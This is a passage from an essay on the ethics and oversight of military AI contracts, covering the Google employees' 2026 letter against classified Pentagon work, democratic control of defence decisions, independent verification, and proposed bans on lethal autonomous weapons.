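The most serious problem is that the people at risk never agreed to rely on either man. A business that dislikes a supplier's principles can buy elsewhere, but a Palestinian whose phone calls an army records has no such choice and may not know which company stores the recordings.

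The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, partly answer this objection. They are not a treaty, but they set out what companies owe to people who are not their customers. A company should respect human rights even where national law demands less. It should look for harms connected with its business, act on them, check whether the action works, and consult the people affected. If a customer causes the harm, the company should use whatever leverage it has to stop it. IHRB notes that a company without enough leverage should consider ending relationships with warring parties, and that it must respond more urgently to more severe harm.

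These duties are hard to carry out in military work. A supplier cannot consult people whom an army is secretly recording, or track harm it cannot see. The Principles do not excuse a company that cannot find out how an army uses its product. It should seek better access and, if that fails, think hard about whether to supply the product at all. But no court or inspector enforces the Principles, so the company still judges its own compliance.

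### The Google employees' letter

On 27 April 2026, more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse to make the company's AI available for classified work. The signatories included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They wrote that AI systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes, as Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reports. They argued that harmful uses could happen on classified networks without Google knowing or being able to stop them, so refusing all such work was the only way to guarantee that Google would not "become associated with such harms".

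Like the Guiding Principles, the signatories treated the inability to check as a reason to stay out. They also thought the duty fell on them personally, writing that their "proximity to this technology creates a responsibility" to prevent its most dangerous uses (quoted in Daily Sabah's *Google workers urge CEO to refuse AI use in Pentagon classified work*). They wanted Google to disclose its defence contracts and create a standing ethics board that included employees, according to Quartz (2026).

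Google had already proposed wording to bar the use of Gemini for domestic mass surveillance and for autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. The employees replied that such safeguards were unenforceable because Pentagon policy prohibits outsiders from imposing controls on its AI systems. The wording that Google reportedly accepted supports their objection. Nolan reports that the agreement says the technology "should not be used for" these purposes, and that experts found that this phrase creates no enforceable duty.

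Google answered the next day in a memo from Kent Walker, its president of global affairs. He wrote that Google had "proudly" worked with defence departments since its earliest days, according to Miller's *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (2026). He also said Google shared the view that today's AI is not suitable for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without human oversight. He argued that staying engaged with governments "will help democracies benefit from responsible technologies", as quoted in The Verge Today's *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026).

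Walker's last argument is reasonable. A democracy that has to defend itself needs good tools, and it may be better to buy them from a company whose staff worry about misuse. But the employees had asked how anyone would know whether the Pentagon misused the tools, and Miller notes that Walker did not explain how compliance would be verified. When the BBC raised similar concerns in October, Google pointed to its process for reviewing contracts, its usage policy and its AI principles, but reviewing a contract before signing it cannot show what happens afterwards.

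One organiser overstated the employees' case by calling classified work "by definition opaque". It is opaque to the public and to most of Google's staff, but people with clearances can examine it if the government lets them. Another organiser asked Google to reject such work "for now", so some employees might accept it if someone independent could check it.

Refusal also does not necessarily prevent harm. It would have kept Google from being associated with a harm, as the letter promised, but after Google left Project Maven, Palantir took over the work and expanded it greatly. Google's withdrawal did not protect the people Maven has since helped to target. That is no reason for Google's engineers to do work they believe is wrong, since people are responsible for what they help to do even if someone else would have done it. But a company's refusal cannot replace a rule that applies to every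 supplier.

Some employees decided they had to leave. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent two months trying to prevent the agreement and wrote a framework for red lines and oversight in government AI contracts. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published in July, Turner accuses powerful people and institutions of failing to keep their ethics promises under pressure. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Liguori resigned in October, telling colleagues to "stay human". Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who also left in October, told the BBC that Google seemed to know little about how the Pentagon used its AI, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the BBC's report.

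Liguori also told the BBC that, in principle, she could never criticise Google in her lifetime. Breese reports that her case helped force the company to reverse its position on gagging former staff. The reversal is useful because employees can provide evidence about their company even when they cannot change its decisions. However, Google's workers have had less to appeal to since the company dropped its pledge on weapons in 2025. Human Rights Watch (2025) pointed out that they had at least been able to cite the old principles when they objected to a project.

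### Should elected governments decide?

The Pentagon argues that commercial companies should not dictate how it uses AI in wartime or in preparing for war. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has likewise said that elected governments should ultimately decide national security policy, according to AiNews' *Google Employees Challenge Pentagon AI Deal Over Classified Oversight*. The argument depends on two claims. The first is that decisions about war belong to people who answer to the public. Voters cannot remove Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as they can a government. The second is that a commander has to know that a tool will work when soldiers' lives depend on it.

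A supplier's veto can let one unelected person decide whether a military operation goes ahead. Elon Musk said in 2023 that he had refused a Ukrainian request to activate his company's Starlink satellite service around Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Some people admired that decision and others were appalled, but voters had no say in it. People who are glad that Amodei drew his red lines may not want every future owner of an important AI company to have the same power.

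However, a veto during an operation is different from a refusal to sell. A company that declines a contract, or insists on terms before signing, leaves the government free to buy elsewhere. Courts have disagreed about how far the Pentagon may penalise such a company, but the democratic argument does not justify a penalty, because winning an election does not entitle a government to its citizens' labour.

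The more serious problem is that the Pentagon interprets its own limits, often in secret, and so checks itself. Astral Codex Ten gives examples. The directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate" human judgement but does not define the word, which the government calls a flexible term. Officials also use "collecting" to mean searching a database of Americans' data rather than building one. A director of national intelligence could therefore answer "no" under oath when a senator asked whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans.

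In the worst example, after the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush's lawyers concluded that he had inherent constitutional power to authorise the bulk collection of telephone and internet records without warrants. The programme collected Americans' data along with foreigners', and many Justice Department officials threatened to resign over it. A special court later oversaw it, and Congress eventually ended it. But the executive branch considered the programme lawful while it lasted, so a supplier that had sold the government an AI model for "any lawful use" would have had little basis in its contract for objecting, even if it had found out.

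Defenders of the Pentagon can fairly reply that the system worked in the end, because Congress stopped the programme. That supports giving the decision to Congress. It is a much weaker argument for letting the Pentagon interpret the rules alone, because voters and legislators cannot correct a policy they don't know about. The democratic argument is strongest when the limits are public and someone outside the Pentagon reports whether it kept to them.

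Democratic control is weakest for foreigners. Elections give Americans some control over the Pentagon, but Iranian parents had no vote on how it chooses targets. The surveillance limits that Anthropic proposed and OpenAI accepted also protect only Americans or "U.S. persons". Leo XIV raised a related concern in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita (30 ottobre 2026)*, the Italian text of his October address, warning that placing someone on a list of suspects risks reducing that person to a piece of data.

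### Should independent parties do the checking?

The case for independent verification starts from what people can reasonably expect of those who put them at risk:

1. People who face a serious risk because of someone else's decision deserve reasons for it.
2. A reason is worth little unless they, or someone acting for them, can test it.
3. They cannot test what a company or an armed force tells them about a system they cannot see.
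4. So someone whom neither the company nor the armed force controls should test it for them.

The first premise reflects a common idea in moral philosophy that people should be able to justify their conduct to everyone it affects. T. M. Scanlon developed this idea in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Brundage and colleagues want this kind of testing for developers' safety claims, and Leo XIV wants it for decisions about the use of AI as well.

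Experts who can verify AI safety are scarce, and a requirement that nobody can meet would either stop useful work or produce careless reports. The shortage seriously limits testing of whether a model would deceive its developer, but it matters less for checking how a customer uses the model. To find out whether an office tracked Americans, an inspector needs a security clearance, the request logs and good knowledge of surveillance law. Governments already employ people with the clearance and legal knowledge, and they would need only modest help from AI specialists to read the logs.

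Secrecy is harder to deal with because some of it saves lives, such as withholding an informant's name or the location of a planned raid. In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson suggested that a government may keep some things secret if the public can openly debate the decision to do so. The details of a raid would pass this test. The Pentagon's interpretation of "intentionally" in its surveillance agreement with OpenAI probably would not, since publishing a definition endangers nobody. An armed force could therefore publish its rules, keep its operations secret, and let a cleared inspector compare the two.

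Verification can also do harm by making a wrong use look respectable. A government that scores its citizens' loyalty could hire a competent auditor, who might truthfully certify that the system was accurate and secure. Officials would then cite the certificate when people objected. The language of AI policy makes this easier. *The Legal Life of Trust* (Angel, 2026) calls trust the master concept of digital governance and notes that policymakers around the world promote "trustworthy AI". *The trustification of AI* (Bareis) includes narratives and rhetoric among the four dimensions of trustworthy AI. A system can sound trustworthy because an inspector found few faults in it, even if nobody considered its purpose.

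Auditors can reduce this danger by stating at the top of a report that they did not assess whether the use was right. They can also refuse the work, as Google's employees wanted their company to do. Neither remedy is complete, since a ministry will quote only the favourable lines and may find another auditor. The philosopher Onora O'Neill gave another reason for caution in her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, arguing that elaborate systems of accountability can distort the work they are supposed to improve because professionals begin to serve the targets. She still wanted people to have information they could check, so that they could place their trust well.

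These objections limit what independent checks can achieve, but they do not support letting companies and armed forces check themselves. Both draw on the same small pool of experts and keep the same secrets, and they have more reason than an outsider to make a doubtful use look acceptable.

### Should some uses be banned whoever checks?

Campaigners against autonomous weapons argue that some uses would remain unacceptable even with better testing. In their view, the decision to kill a particular person is a moral judgement, which only a human being can make and answer for. They therefore believe a machine should never make it, however accurate or carefully inspected the machine is.

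Leo XIV argues in *Magnifica Humanitas*, the encyclical he issued in May 2026, that moral judgement "cannot be reduced to calculation" because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognition of the other as a person. According to PPC Land, which quotes the passage, he also considers it impermissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to AI. In October he encouraged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, had warned in August that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines".

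Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has made the best-known argument against banning autonomous weapons. He argues that soldiers sometimes kill civilians because they are frightened, exhausted or vengeful. If machines could one day follow the laws of war more reliably, a ban would lead to avoidable civilian deaths, and an absolute ban would be hard to defend. But this argument depends on showing that the machines would do better in a real war, and the armed forces that want them would hold most of the evidence. Until someone independent can test that claim, there is a good case for a ban even on Arkin's reasoning.

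A ban also needs to define sensibly which weapons it covers. Even the critics at Astral Codex Ten think some fully autonomous weapons are appropriate today, such as missile defences for naval ships. A ship may have only seconds to respond, and its target is a missile. Guterres and Spoljaric's wording would allow such defences, because they object to machines that target humans.

The strongest objection is that a government could sign a ban and ignore it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme after joining it. The 1997 treaty against landmines has no permanent inspectorate either, but it did better. Campaigners published yearly reports on who used mines, and the trade in them shrank, even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. Mines leave physical evidence that a journalist or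 a doctor can find. In 2025, however, several European countries began to leave the treaty because they feared Russia.

Autonomous weapons are closer to the biological case, because the forbidden feature may be a few lines of software. A ban would still make violations easier to prove than present rules do. An investigator would have to show that a machine chose and attacked a person without a human decision, but would not also have to argue about whether the human judgement involved was "appropriate".

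Leo XIV's standard is more demanding than a ban on fully autonomous weapons. He wants decisions about life and the use of force to remain under "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight". A strike that an officer approves with little scrutiny may satisfy the Pentagon's directive, but the approval is hardly informed. Armed forces could agree to keep records of how officers approve targets and open a sample to outside inspectors after a war, when most of the reasons for secrecy have passed. The Pentagon is unlikely to volunteer for such inspections, given its silence about the Minab inquiry.
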